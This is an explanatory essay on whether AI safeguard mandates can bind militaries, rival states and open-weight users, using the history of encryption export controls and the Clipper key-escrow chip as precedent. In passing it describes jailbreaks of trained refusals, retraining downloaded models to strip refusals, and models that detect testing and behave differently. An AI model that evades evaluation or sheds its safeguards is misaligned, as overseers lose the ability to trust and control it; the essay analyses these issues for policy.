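# Can AI safeguards be made universal when militaries and rival states opt out? The evidence from encryption and from AI

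## What would a universal AI safety mandate require, and who could stay outside it?

AI safeguards are features in or around an AI system that are meant to prevent harm. The companies that develop the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have so far made most of the decisions about them, including which requests a model refuses, what staff monitor and how much testing comes before a release. A mandate would make some of these safeguards a legal duty, with a penalty for leaving them out. By early 2026 lawmakers had done this only in part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review written by independent experts for governments, describes the European Union's AI Act, which sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and California's SB 53, which covers the disclosure of safety plans and the reporting of incidents.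 Much of this concerns what a company documents and discloses. A universal mandate would go further and require the same protective feature in every capable system, whoever builds or uses it, including armies and foreign governments.

### Where safeguards sit

A developer can train a safeguard into the model itself, such as refusing requests for bomb-making instructions. People rate the model's answers, and training adjusts the model towards the answers they rate well. The resulting refusal is a learned tendency, not a hard rule, and people keep finding ways round it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a crowd-sourcing effort that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

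Other safeguards run alongside the model. A filter is a separate program that reads the user's request or the model's answer and blocks it if it looks harmful. Providers can also monitor accounts over time and cut off a customer whose requests, taken together, look like preparation for a crime. Other safeguards are added to the output itself. An image watermark, for example, is a faint pattern across the pixels that viewers do not notice but software can detect.

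Chips can also carry safeguards, such as a mechanism that confirms to an inspector that only authorised programs are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists twenty such mechanisms and sorts them by whether they detect what a chip is computing, prove a claim about it, or constrain it. Most proposals of this kind are aimed at large data centres.

Tests before release differ from other safeguards because they add nothing to the product itself. A "red team" acts as an attacker and tries to make the model do harm, and the developer then decides whether to release the model, fix it or hold it back. A clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because red teams with little time or access miss things, and models increasingly detect that they are being tested and respond differently than in ordinary use.

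Who can remove a safeguard depends on where it sits and how the model is released. A model's weights are the numerical parameters that turn an input into an output. The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own computers, and customers use the model over the internet. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, run them and alter them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but anyone who holds the weights can train the refusals out. Filters and account monitoring run on the provider's machines, so a downloaded copy lacks them unless the new owner installs some. Once the weights are published, no one can recall the copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, which suggests that downloadable models may fairly soon be able to do whatever hosted models can do today.

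### Four conditions for enforcement

Enforcing a mandate requires four conditions. Lawmakers must be able to specify the required feature, and someone must be able to check for it. The supply chain must have an enforcement point, a stage with few enough actors that a government can inspect and compel them. The penalty must also matter to the people who would otherwise evade the mandate. A mandate that meets only three of these conditions may still achieve very little.

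An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues that the best export rules rest on a number, because a rule that lets a company export a chip made at 15 nanometres but not one made at 7 leaves nothing to interpret. The article contrasts this with a rule on software for geospatial imagery, which contains no numbers and depends on what the software is for, even though the same code might process medical images or scenes in a game. A rule on what AI models must refuse would resemble the imagery rule more than the chip rule. For example, an account of the main weaknesses in national plans against biological attack is as useful to a health ministry as to an attacker, and the wording of a request for it does not show which of them is asking. A legislature could instead require a model to refuse some percentage of a fixed list of requests, but developers would then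 probably train their models to refuse those particular requests.

Checking compliance is harder than it looks because inspectors need evidence they can trust. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of twenty ways to govern models while they run, distinguishes monitoring, which yields evidence about what a system is doing, from verification, which gives assurance that the evidence is sound. An inspector who reads a company's own logs has evidence but no assurance that the logs are accurate. According to the survey, a tool that tracks which region or data centre served a request is ready to deploy, but a certificate for each output, backed by proof from the chip of which program ran, still needs research and development.

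A government can enforce a mandate on hosted models through the company that runs them. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to obtain licences before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts that the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled the models for everyone worldwide, including domestic users the order did not cover. Published weights cannot be switched off in this way. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that developers lose control of a model when they publish its weights, and that controls can still work after that, but only at the right chokepoints.

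People take the penalty for granted more often than any other condition. A fine matters to a company with customers and bank accounts in the country that imposes it, but it means little to a fraud ring whose members already risk prison and nothing to a foreign intelligence service.

A law requiring every image generator to watermark its output is a simple case. The law can specify the requirement clearly by naming a detector that must find the mark in, say, 99 of every 100 images, even after ordinary compression or cropping. Compliance is also easy to check, at least for services open to the public, because an inspector can generate a thousand images and run the detector on them. Testing the generator helps much less with a picture already circulating online, because people can remove or forge watermarks. A picture without a mark might be a photograph, a generated image whose watermark someone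 removed, or the output of a generator outside the law's reach.

Regulators can enforce a labeling rule through hosted image services, but they have no similar point of control over a person who runs a downloaded generator at home. The penalty would persuade a firm that sells subscriptions, but someone who makes fake nude pictures for blackmail already faces worse punishment and does it anyway. The likely result is that most generated images would carry a label, but a good share of the ones lawmakers had in mind would not. The rule might still be worth having, depending on whether its purpose is to inform the public about ordinary images or to stop blackmailers.

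### Four ways out

Even a mandate that met all four conditions at home would leave some users outside it, through a legal exemption, a contract that removes the safeguard, a foreign jurisdiction, or an altered copy of an open-weight model. The most useful distinction among these routes is who could close each one.

A legal exemption places a user or a purpose, usually defence, outside the mandate. A defence ministry can then lawfully run a model without the safeguard. The legislature that wrote the exemption could also repeal it, so closing this gap depends on political will and faces no technical obstacle.

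A government customer can use a contract to remove safeguards that the law does not require of it. AI companies set their own limits on what customers may do with a model, and the customer can negotiate those limits away, for example through an "any lawful use" term, which lets it use the model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's policy forbids it. Such a contract is different from a legal exemption, but the two reinforce each other. If a statute already exempts the armed forces, only the supplier's limits remain, and a contract can remove those too. A supplier can refuse to sign, and a legislature can prevent any contract from waiving the safeguard by making it compulsory for military buyers.

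A developer abroad answers to another government, so bringing it under the mandate takes that government's consent or control over something the developer needs, such as chips. For the most capable systems, few governments are involved. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, two countries, the United States and China, control about ninety per cent of the computing power that companies use to develop and run these systems. An agreement among so few governments is simpler to imagine, but it may be no easier to reach, because these two are rivals.

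Almost anyone with some skill and a suitable computer can avoid a mandate by altering a copy of an open-weight model. Retraining the model on examples of harmful requests with compliant answers weakens its refusals. Websites that host downloads can remove a dangerous model, which is a real obstacle to casual users, but a determined user can find another copy. No legislature, supplier or treaty can fully close this gap once the weights are published, though a rule that applies before publication could keep some models from being released.

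One model can fall into both of these last gaps, foreign development and open weights. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and scheduled the release of its full weights for the same month. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, British and American government testers then found that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations. A British law requiring models to refuse such operations would be hard to enforce against Moonshot. Even if Moonshot complied, a user in Britain could still train the refusals out of a downloaded copy.

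### Why encryption is the usual precedent

Governments have faced many of the same problems with encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, compares the two technologies because both produce something non-physical, an algorithm or a file, and both have commercial and military uses. The state therefore has a security interest in something that ordinary businesses also need. States also tried two approaches to encryption that are now being considered for AI. They restricted access through export controls, which require government permission to send a product, software or knowledge abroad or to foreign nationals. They also tried to redesign encryption through key escrow, in which someone holds a copy of the key so that the state can read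 the traffic. By about 2000, the Clinton administration had relaxed the export rules and stopped trying to control encryption at home, according to *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories.

Commentators on the June 2026 order against Anthropic quickly cited this history. A security practitioner writing for ISACA, a professional association, recalled that strong cryptography had once been in a similar position, and Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, judged that export controls on software and data have fared far worse than controls on physical goods. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that by December the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, was considering security clearances for people in the AI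 industry who do sensitive cryptographic work. The cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math" and that foreign companies would do the research instead.

Encryption is an imperfect precedent for AI, as Vermeer acknowledges. It began inside government and found commercial uses later, whereas commercial uses have driven recent AI. The dangers discussed for AI are probably larger. Most importantly, the most capable AI models currently need scarce equipment that a government could count or withhold, while encryption did not. The comparison is therefore closer for a model that people can download and run on ordinary machines than for one that runs in a data centre.

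Much of the argument over encryption concerned the length of keys. A key is a secret number that the sender's program uses to scramble a message and the recipient's program uses to unscramble it. The scrambling method is usually public, so secrecy depends entirely on the key. An eavesdropper with no better option can try every possible key until readable text appears.

Computers store a key as a string of bits, each of them 0 or 1. One bit allows two keys, two bits allow four, and *n* bits allow 2ⁿ. Each added bit doubles the search because every existing key now comes in two versions, one with a 0 on the end and one with a 1. A 40-bit key therefore has 2⁴⁰ possibilities, or 1,099,511,627,776, about 1.1 trillion. A 56-bit key is only sixteen bits longer, but sixteen doublings multiply the total by 2¹⁶, which is 65,536. For a machine that tries a billion keys a second, the difference looks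 like this:

| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

On average, a search finds the right key after trying half of the possible keys. Using a faster machine, or many machines together, shortens all these times proportionally, which makes breaking a 56-bit key feasible but makes no practical difference at 128 bits. The extra bits add almost no work for the user.

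These figures apply to ciphers in which the same key encrypts and decrypts, and to attackers with no shortcut. Public-key cryptography uses a pair of keys, one of which the owner can publish. It needs much longer keys for the same strength because mathematical shortcuts exist. Researchers also find new weaknesses. In early December 2026, according to Geo News, the NSA and American technology firms announced that one or more important cryptographic protocols were weaker than people had believed.

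Key length was convenient for regulators, though, because it was a clear number, like the nanometre figure for a chip, and American officials could set a limit on it. Vermeer records that products with encryption above a certain strength failed the national security review and could not be sold abroad.

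## Did export controls stop strong encryption from spreading?

American export controls did not keep strong encryption from people who went looking for it, but they probably delayed its arrival in ordinary software, where it protects people who never think about encryption. Arguments over whether the controls failed often make no progress because one side counts the products that existed and the other looks at what most people used.

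Officials hoped only to delay the spread of strong encryption. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a study that Congress had ordered, lists two aims for the policy, to slow that spread around the world and to give the government a way to monitor and influence what companies built. Senior intelligence officials accepted that they would be able to read less and less foreign traffic in the long run. So the widespread use of strong encryption today does not by itself show that the policy failed.

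### The munitions list and the 40-bit limit

For decades the United States classed encryption as a munition. Companies needed a licence from the State Department, which took advice from the NSA, to sell it abroad, and until 1983 they needed a separate licence for each export. According to *Encryption Export Controls*, a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, officials did not have to consider whether the customer could buy something equivalent elsewhere, and no court could review their decision to list a product as a munition. The seller also had to name the final customer. Diffie and Landau (2000), who both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems, point out in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* that much commercial trade runs through resellers, who may not know who the buyer is or may not want to say.

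In 1992 the software industry won a faster route to export approval. Mass-market software could move to the Commerce Department's more lenient list if it used one of two named ciphers with a 40-bit key. If the program used a public key for key exchange, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, the public key could be no longer than 512 bits. To check compliance, the State Department sent the company some data and a random key. The company encrypted the data with its product, and the product qualified if the result matched the known answer.

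This rule was unusually enforceable, because officials could test for it and it applied to a fairly small group of American companies that had a lot to lose. Its weakness was the 40-bit limit itself. The National Research Council's committee looked for an analytical basis for the figure, found none, and concluded that it was most likely a political compromise. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, recovered the 40-bit key protecting a test order submitted to Netscape, the browser company, in its "secure" mode. It took him eight days with about 120 workstations and a few larger machines. A few months later a student at MIT did the same in eight days on a single graphics computer worth $83,000.

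Some customers could get stronger encryption. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, because officials thought the world's financial system was worth protecting, and American companies could usually get licences for their own foreign offices. But the committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational's customer-support offices in China and apparently copied computer files. Export rules had made it hard to install encryption there because a Chinese company owned the site.

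The State Department and the NSA also claimed authority over software that contained no encryption if it had a socket, a place where users could plug in their own. Developers became cautious, sometimes more than the law required. Kerberos, for example, was mainly a tool for verifying who is logging in to a computer, and the rules were supposed to treat such authentication tools leniently. Most of the sites that distributed it still removed all the cryptographic code.

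### Code in a book

Export rules written for packaged products worked badly on individuals who gave programs away. Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), an email encryption program with keys far longer than the rules allowed. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year, and the case ended without charges or an explanation. Diffie and Landau suspect that one reason was a book of PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, which MIT Press had published in a typeface designed for scanners. Anyone abroad could buy the book and scan it to get the program, and the government did not try to stop its sale.

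The regulations came to cover encryption code in electronic form but not in printed books, as Hecker (2000) explains in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)*. They exempted other software that was given away free, but not free encryption software. It is hard to see what the distinction between print and electronic code protected, since a printed page is easy to turn into a file. The government held that a program on a disk is a working device while a page is speech, and three lawsuits tested that position.

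The government won the earliest ruling. The State Department had let the plaintiff, Karn, export a book of encryption code but not a diskette containing the same code. A federal district court in Washington upheld the refusal because officials were regulating what the diskette could do, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. The court also declined to second-guess a foreign-policy judgement about whether the spread of encryption was harmful. After the rules changed, the same court ordered a hearing on whether the diskette and the book differed for someone trying to build a working system.

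Daniel Bernstein, a former graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online. A district court in California held that source code is speech under the First Amendment and that the export licensing scheme was a prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before publishing. In May 1999 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadlines, and that rejected applicants could not go to court. The dissenting judge thought that most people use encryption code to protect their messages and very few use it to express anything. In September 1999 the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, but the rehearing never took place because new regulations came first. In February 2000 the Commerce Department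 told Bernstein that he could post his code.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his website. Officials told him he needed licences for the programs but not for a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. He sued, but a district court ruled against him in 1998, calling source code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that national security might still outweigh that protection. It sent the case back to the lower court to be considered under the new export rules.

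Only one appeals ruling in these cases struck down the export controls, and it lasted less than five months. The Supreme Court never considered the question. But the lawsuits gave the government a reason to settle the matter by regulation before it could lose permanently in court, and Diffie and Landau report that officials were delighted to avoid that risk.

### Key recovery, Wassenaar and the retreat of 2000

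By the mid-1990s the government had tried and failed to popularise Clipper, an encryption chip to which federal agencies would hold the keys. It then used export permission to encourage companies to build something similar. In November 1996 President Clinton took commercial encryption off the munitions list and put the Commerce Department in charge of its export. Under the rule that followed in December, companies could export encryption of any strength if it included key recovery, a newer name for key escrow. For two years they could also export 56-bit products without key recovery if they submitted a business plan for developing products that had it. Clinton's order also stated that exports might do harm even when comparable foreign products were available, so officials did not have to grant a licence just because such products existed.

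The small number of formal refusals is a poor guide to how much the export rules blocked. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption (Section 742.15)*, the Commerce Department's own justification of the controls, counts 1,753 licence applications in fiscal year 1998. Officials approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the rest without action. But Hecker told developers that they should expect a refusal as a matter of course in many encryption cases, and a company that expects a refusal has little reason to apply.

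The administration dropped the business-plan condition in September 1998, before its two years were up, and let companies export 56-bit products after a single review. By then, Diffie and Landau write, customers around the world had come to expect 128 bits.

American officials knew that national export controls would be less effective if other producing countries did not adopt them. They tried to fix this mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate export controls on arms and on goods with both civilian and military uses. Until 1998, its rules let members export mass-market encryption software with keys of any length. In December 1998, the members ended this exemption. They removed controls on all products with keys of 56 bits or less and on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, and agreed to control stronger ones.

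Diffie and Landau call this a coup for the Clinton administration, but each member still decided for itself how to apply the list. Denmark had no controls, while France restricted encryption even at home. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an interception network run by the United States, Britain and their English-speaking allies. Many Europeans concluded that the Americans were using it for commercial spying, and governments that had disagreed about encryption now wanted it to protect themselves from an ally. In June 2000 the European Union ended its export controls on encryption for trade among its members and with close partners, including the United States. The attempt to bind other states had lasted about eighteen months, at least among the countries whose companies competed most directly with American ones.

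The administration was also losing at home. A majority of the House, 258 members, had sponsored a bill to relax the controls. Five committees had cleared it, although two of them had rewritten it to keep strict controls. On 16 September 1999 Vice President Gore, who was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support, announced that the government would change the rules itself, which left the president's legal powers over encryption intact.

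The new rules took effect on 14 January 2000. After a technical review, a company could sell encryption of any key length to any customer outside government, except in embargoed countries. It could also sell retail products to governments. These were roughly products on general sale that a buyer could not easily modify, and high-end network equipment did not count. According to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports after export, and licensed sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and militaries. In July 2000 the administration dropped most of the remaining requirements for the European Union and eight other countries, to match what the Europeans had done.

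Diffie and Landau think this was a clever compromise. The government gave up control over millions of ordinary users but kept it over a few customers it could still watch. American intelligence agencies were mostly interested in other states' national communication systems, and the equipment that protects such a system is large, expensive and sold to a buyer who is easy to identify.

### Counting foreign products

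The industry's best argument against the controls was that foreigners could buy strong encryption from someone else. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, had been counting foreign encryption products since 1993, and by December 1997 it had found 656 from 29 countries. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) updated the count for George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. In three weeks, mostly by searching the web, they added 149 products, for a total of 805 from 35 countries. At least 167 of the 805 used a strong algorithm, defined as one that allowed keys longer than 56 bits.

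Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry coalition, paid for part of the work, and two of the five authors worked for a security company. I would not dismiss the count for that reason, because the products were real and the appendix listed them.

The larger problem is that a count of products doesn't measure how many people used them, so an obscure free program counted for as much as a browser with millions of users. The growth since 1997 may also include products that the earlier survey missed. Mexico's total rose from one to six because the researchers came across a single company, founded in 1996.

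The survey is more persuasive on displacement, the movement of customers from products covered by a rule to products that aren't. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, sold internet-banking software with stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. A US government advisory committee, whose report Hoffman and colleagues reprint, said Brokat had captured half of the European internet-banking market. Foreign companies also used the controls in their advertising. JCP, a British firm, called American export products "crippled", and Cybernetica, an Estonian one, promised long keys and no back doors.

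A few years earlier, a study by the Commerce Department and the NSA had come to nearly the opposite conclusion. The agencies finished it in 1995 and published a declassified version in January 1996. Its main finding, according to the press release reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *PRD/NSC 48*, was that American software continued to dominate world markets. The NSA examined 28 foreign encryption programs and found some less secure than advertised. According to the National Research Council, the study found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer.

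The NSA was not a neutral judge of rules it helped administer, but the two studies conflict less than they seem to. Hoffman and colleagues counted every product with cryptography, including many specialist tools that customers had to find, buy and install. The government looked mainly at the operating systems, browsers and office programs people already had, most of which were made by American companies. In 1999, a bank in Stuttgart could buy strong encryption even though most of its customers still used 40-bit browsers.

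### Evidence of delay

The National Research Council's committee, which made the most careful assessment at the time, concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact in retarding" the use of encryption worldwide. American companies accounted for more than half of the world's sales of information technology, few foreign companies offered products with encryption built in, and American companies were complaining of lost sales. The committee's judgement deserves some weight because thirteen of its sixteen members had security clearances and it still recommended loosening the controls.

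The committee also acknowledged that few people used encryption even in the United States, where no law restricted it, so perhaps people did not care much about security. It thought that indifference and the controls had both played a part.

Low use of strong encryption in the United States is weaker evidence of indifference than it looks, because the controls affected the American market too. Diffie and Landau explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad. Selling a strong version at home and a weak one elsewhere was expensive, the two versions had to work together, and foreign customers could tell they were getting the inferior one. Many companies therefore built one weak product for everyone. The Commerce and NSA study likewise acknowledged that the controls might have discouraged American companies from making their general-purpose software more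 secure.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the export controls, conclude that the controls succeeded for forty of their fifty years. Their opposition makes this conclusion more credible, although critics also had a reason to stress the effects they were complaining about. The Commerce Department said in its reports that the controls were achieving their purpose, but it gave no measurement of how much encryption they had prevented. Nobody seems to have produced a good estimate of how many years the controls delayed the spread of strong encryption, and it is not obvious how anyone could, because there was no comparable world market without the American rules.

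Delaying the spread of encryption in ordinary products could help an intelligence agency even though anyone who cared enough could download PGP. Interception equipment has a fraction of a second to select which messages to record, and it can do this only if it can read them. When few people encrypt, the encrypted messages stand out and the agency can store them all for later, but when many people do, even with 40-bit keys, there are too many to store and no quick way to choose among them.

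The controls did much less against the most capable targets. The National Research Council notes that major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice, which American export rules could not affect. Most of the people the rules left exposed used whatever encryption came with their computers, and a great many of them were of no interest to any intelligence service.

Several changes ended the delay in the late 1990s. Internet commerce created new demand for encryption. Open-source software, which programmers around the world write and share freely, left officials with no single manufacturer to license. The Bureau of Export Administration conceded in 2001 that controls on such software were harder to enforce. The American military also wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial products, and it needed those products to be secure. Diffie and Landau argue that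 the only way to get manufacturers to build in strong encryption for the government was to let them sell it to everyone else.

### What the weak ciphers left behind

Software kept supporting weak encryption long after export law stopped requiring it. In the mid-1990s engineers designed SSL, the forerunner of today's TLS, to protect connections between browsers and websites. A browser sold abroad could use only weak encryption, so a website that wanted foreign visitors had to offer it alongside the strong kind. The designers included "export-grade" options, with the 512-bit limit on public keys, and let the browser and server negotiate which to use. After 2000 there was no legal reason to keep the weak options, but many servers kept them because the usual advice was to support every cipher for compatibility.

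In March 2015 researchers announced an attack called FREAK that used these leftovers. The attacker sits between a browser and a website, for instance on a shared network. When the browser requests a normal connection, the attacker changes the request to one for export-grade encryption. The server replies with a 512-bit public key. The browser should reject this key because it didn't request a weak one, but a bug made many browsers accept it. The browser then uses the weak key to encrypt the secret on which the session's security depends.

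A public key of this type contains a large number that is the product of two primes, and anyone who finds the primes can decrypt the secret that the browser sent. By 2015, finding them for a 512-bit key took a few hours and about $100, according to the security publisher Feisty Duck. Some servers used the same weak key for a long time, so factoring it once could expose many sessions. An attacker who has the secret can forge the final messages that the browser and server use to check that nobody has tampered with the negotiation.

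Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet and found that 36.7 per cent of web servers with certificates that browsers trusted still accepted the export-grade option. The share was 26.3 per cent among all servers offering encrypted connections and 9.6 per cent among the million most popular domains. An attacker could exploit these servers only when a visitor's browser was also faulty. *Attack of the week* (2015), a post by cryptographer Matthew Green, reports that most of the trusted servers seemed to belong to content distribution networks, companies that deliver web pages for many sites. This probably helps explain why the share fell from 36.7 to 6.5 per cent within a week. The vulnerable sites included those of the White House, the FBI's tip line and the NSA.

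Logjam, which researchers described later in 2015, was a similar attack on Diffie-Hellman, a different method of key exchange. In Diffie-Hellman, the two sides build a shared secret using a large prime number that can be public. The export-grade version used a 512-bit prime. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, explains that an attacker needed about a week of computing for each prime, and could then break any connection that used it in less than a minute. Because 82 per cent of the vulnerable popular sites shared a single prime that came with a common web-server program, one week of computing was enough to attack all of those sites. The export option was available on 8.5 per cent of the million most popular domains and 3.4 per cent of servers with trusted certificates.

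Adrian argues that FREAK would not have existed if the government had lifted its export rules before engineers drafted the 1996 version of the protocol. But FREAK also needed the browser bug and administrators who had never switched off the old options. Logjam is harder to blame on careless programming, because the flaw was in the protocol itself and a browser had no way to tell an export-grade exchange from a normal one. Both attacks could hit Americans with modern browsers, whom the export limits had never been meant to cover.

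## Why did key escrow fail as a built-in requirement?

Key escrow was a more ambitious policy than export control, which aimed to delay strong encryption. Under escrow, the American government would let people use strong encryption but build in a way for the state to read what they encrypted. The policy failed mainly because adoption was voluntary and anyone who wanted to avoid it had easy alternatives. The technical flaw that made it notorious was probably the easiest of its problems to fix.

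In 1992 AT&T announced a device that connected between a phone and its handset to encrypt calls. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, recalls that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a replacement whose encryption police could unlock. Blaze was a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, but he learned of the plan from the *New York Times*. In April 1993 the government announced the replacement, the Clipper chip, and AT&T announced a phone device that used it. The government had agreed to buy a large number of these devices at more than $1,000 each, and AT&T recalled the original model. Other manufacturers had a reason to adopt escrow too, because officials would let them export escrowed products.

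### How the Clipper chip worked

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA had designed. Skipjack's 80-bit key was 24 bits longer than that of DES, the standard cipher of the time, so an attacker had about 17 million times as many keys to try. The police were supposed to get the key instead of searching for it.

*Key Escrowing Today* (Denning and Smid, 1994) is an insiders' account. Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist, had reviewed the system for the government, and Miles Smid managed the programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Each chip held a 32-bit serial number, a unique 80-bit "unit key", and an 80-bit "family key" that all the chips shared.

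When two people made a secure call, their devices agreed on a session key, a fresh 80-bit key for that call. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Eighty of these bits were the session key, encrypted with the sender's unit key. Another 32 were the sender's serial number. The last 16 were a checksum, a short number calculated from the other data so that the receiver could detect tampering. The chip encrypted the whole block with the family key before sending it. If the checksum was wrong, the receiving chip would not decrypt anything.

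Police officers with a lawful wiretap would record the call and the access field. A special processor used the family key to decrypt the field and show the serial number, but the session key was still encrypted with the unit key. The officers then sent the serial number and proof of their legal authority to two escrow agencies, NIST and a division of the Treasury, which each held one share of that chip's unit key. Combining the shares gave the unit key, which decrypted the session key needed to decrypt the call.

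The two shares were combined by exclusive-or, which compares them bit by bit and writes 0 where they match and 1 where they differ. If one agency held 0110 and the other held 1100, the key would be 1010. One share alone was useless, because for every possible key, some value of the missing share would produce it. A corrupt official at the Treasury could therefore learn nothing about the key without an accomplice at NIST.

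The agencies also took many more ordinary precautions. Officers from both agencies had to be present when a contractor programmed the chips. The agencies kept their encrypted key shares on floppy disks in safes and would take the disks to the police on request. The police had to erase the unit key when their authority to listen expired. A later, automated version was meant to let the police decrypt a call within two hours of asking. When Denning and Smid wrote, the agencies had not yet released any keys for a real investigation.

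The government kept Skipjack secret because engineers who knew how it worked could have built products that used the strong cipher but left out the access field. Secrecy also required putting Skipjack inside a tamper-resistant chip, since anyone can take ordinary software apart.

### The 16-bit checksum

In 1994 Blaze found a way to use Skipjack that kept the police from decrypting the messages. The NSA had given him sample cards containing a more advanced version of the chip and had agreed to let him publish his findings. He wanted to know how the hardware forced people to send a genuine access field.

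Some obvious tricks failed because the receiving chip rejected a field if Blaze changed a single bit of it or reused it from an earlier session key. But the chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could check only the field's checksum, not whether the encrypted session key inside was real.

A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 (2¹⁶) possible values, so a random 128-bit block has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A cheater could try random blocks on their own chip until it accepted one, after 65,536 tries on average, and then send that block in place of the real field. The recipient's chip would accept it and decrypt the message as usual. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and key.

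Blaze put the search time at 28 minutes in his draft, and Denning and Smid put it at about 42. A longer checksum would have stopped the search, since 32 bits would have lengthened it from 42 minutes to about five years.

The designers knew this but had no room for a longer checksum. According to NIST (1994), industry engineers had opposed any checksum, because noise on a line could corrupt the field and cut off an honest user. They eventually accepted one on the condition that the whole field stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 of these. The designers first allotted 25 bits to the serial number, then raised this to 32 so that several manufacturers could each have their own range, which left 16 bits for the checksum. Keeping the shorter serial number would have allowed a checksum seven bits longer, and the search would have taken nearly four days.

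The more general mistake was to test only whether the field had the right form, when the police needed one that worked. Only the escrow agencies could have tested whether it worked, and they would see a serial number too late, after a wiretap had begun. Similarly, an inspector who can read only an AI company's own logs can check that they look right but not that they are accurate.

NIST replied in June 1994 that Clipper had met its "basic design objective" of giving users very secure communications that the police could still tap with lawful authority. It pointed out that nobody would wait half an hour for a phone call to connect, and that the finished cards would have extra protection. Denning and Smid describe one such measure, a counter that could lock the card after too many false fields. They add that AT&T's phone device gave its owner no way to test false fields and stopped waiting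 if a valid one did not arrive quickly. The trick would also have been less useful on a two-way call, because the honest person's device would send a genuine field containing the same session key.

This is a fair defence of the telephone. But NIST also argued that people who wanted to escape surveillance would choose something simpler, such as using a device without escrow or encrypting their message before Clipper did. That is a good reason not to worry much about Blaze's attack, but in making the argument NIST came close to admitting that Clipper could not stop the people it was meant for.

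### Would a better design have survived?

Clipper had so many problems that we can't tell from its failure alone which of them mattered. The checksum was fixable. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret, which bothered cryptographers, who usually trust a cipher only after outsiders have attacked it for years. To reassure them, the government invited five independent experts to examine Skipjack, who found no significant risk of a hidden trapdoor. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

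Blaze puts more weight on cost. By the 1990s, software could encrypt messages for almost nothing, but Clipper required people to buy a chip. He thinks the market would never have accepted this, even if the government had solved the technical problems and won people's trust. AT&T was the only company that made a full product with the system, so the policy depended on one company's sales. The lack of other manufacturers looks more like a result of weak demand than a separate cause of failure, since others would probably have joined if customers had wanted the chip.

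A better design got something like a test a few years later. By 1997 companies were selling key recovery, the newer form of escrow, in ordinary software that used public ciphers. In one version, the program encrypts a file with a random key and stores a copy of that key in the file's header, encrypted with the public key of the user's employer. The employer can unlock the copy if the user loses the original or leaves the company. This design needs no special chip or secret cipher, and no government agency has to hold any keys.

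Some customers did want key recovery. Denning (1997), in *Encryption Policy and Market Trends*, reports that manufacturers were building it into products for stored data, because a company that loses its key can no longer read its files. Demand was much weaker for phone calls and other messages in transit, where losing the key doesn't destroy any information. Some companies wanted it for messages too. The Shell group, for example, had set up key recovery for all its encrypted data. One reason to include messages was to investigate employees suspected of fraud or of selling secrets.

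Police wiretaps depend on keys that customers had little reason to keep, so governments tried to create the demand themselves. The Clinton administration picked ten pilot projects in federal systems, and the European Commission was drafting a plan for a network of trusted organisations that would hold keys and hand them to national authorities under a warrant. Blaze writes that the American government had given up on key escrow by the end of the 1990s.

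Escrow failed for communications even after designers removed the special hardware, the secret cipher and the dependence on AT&T. Adoption was still voluntary and brought most users no benefit, and somebody had to guard a growing store of keys.

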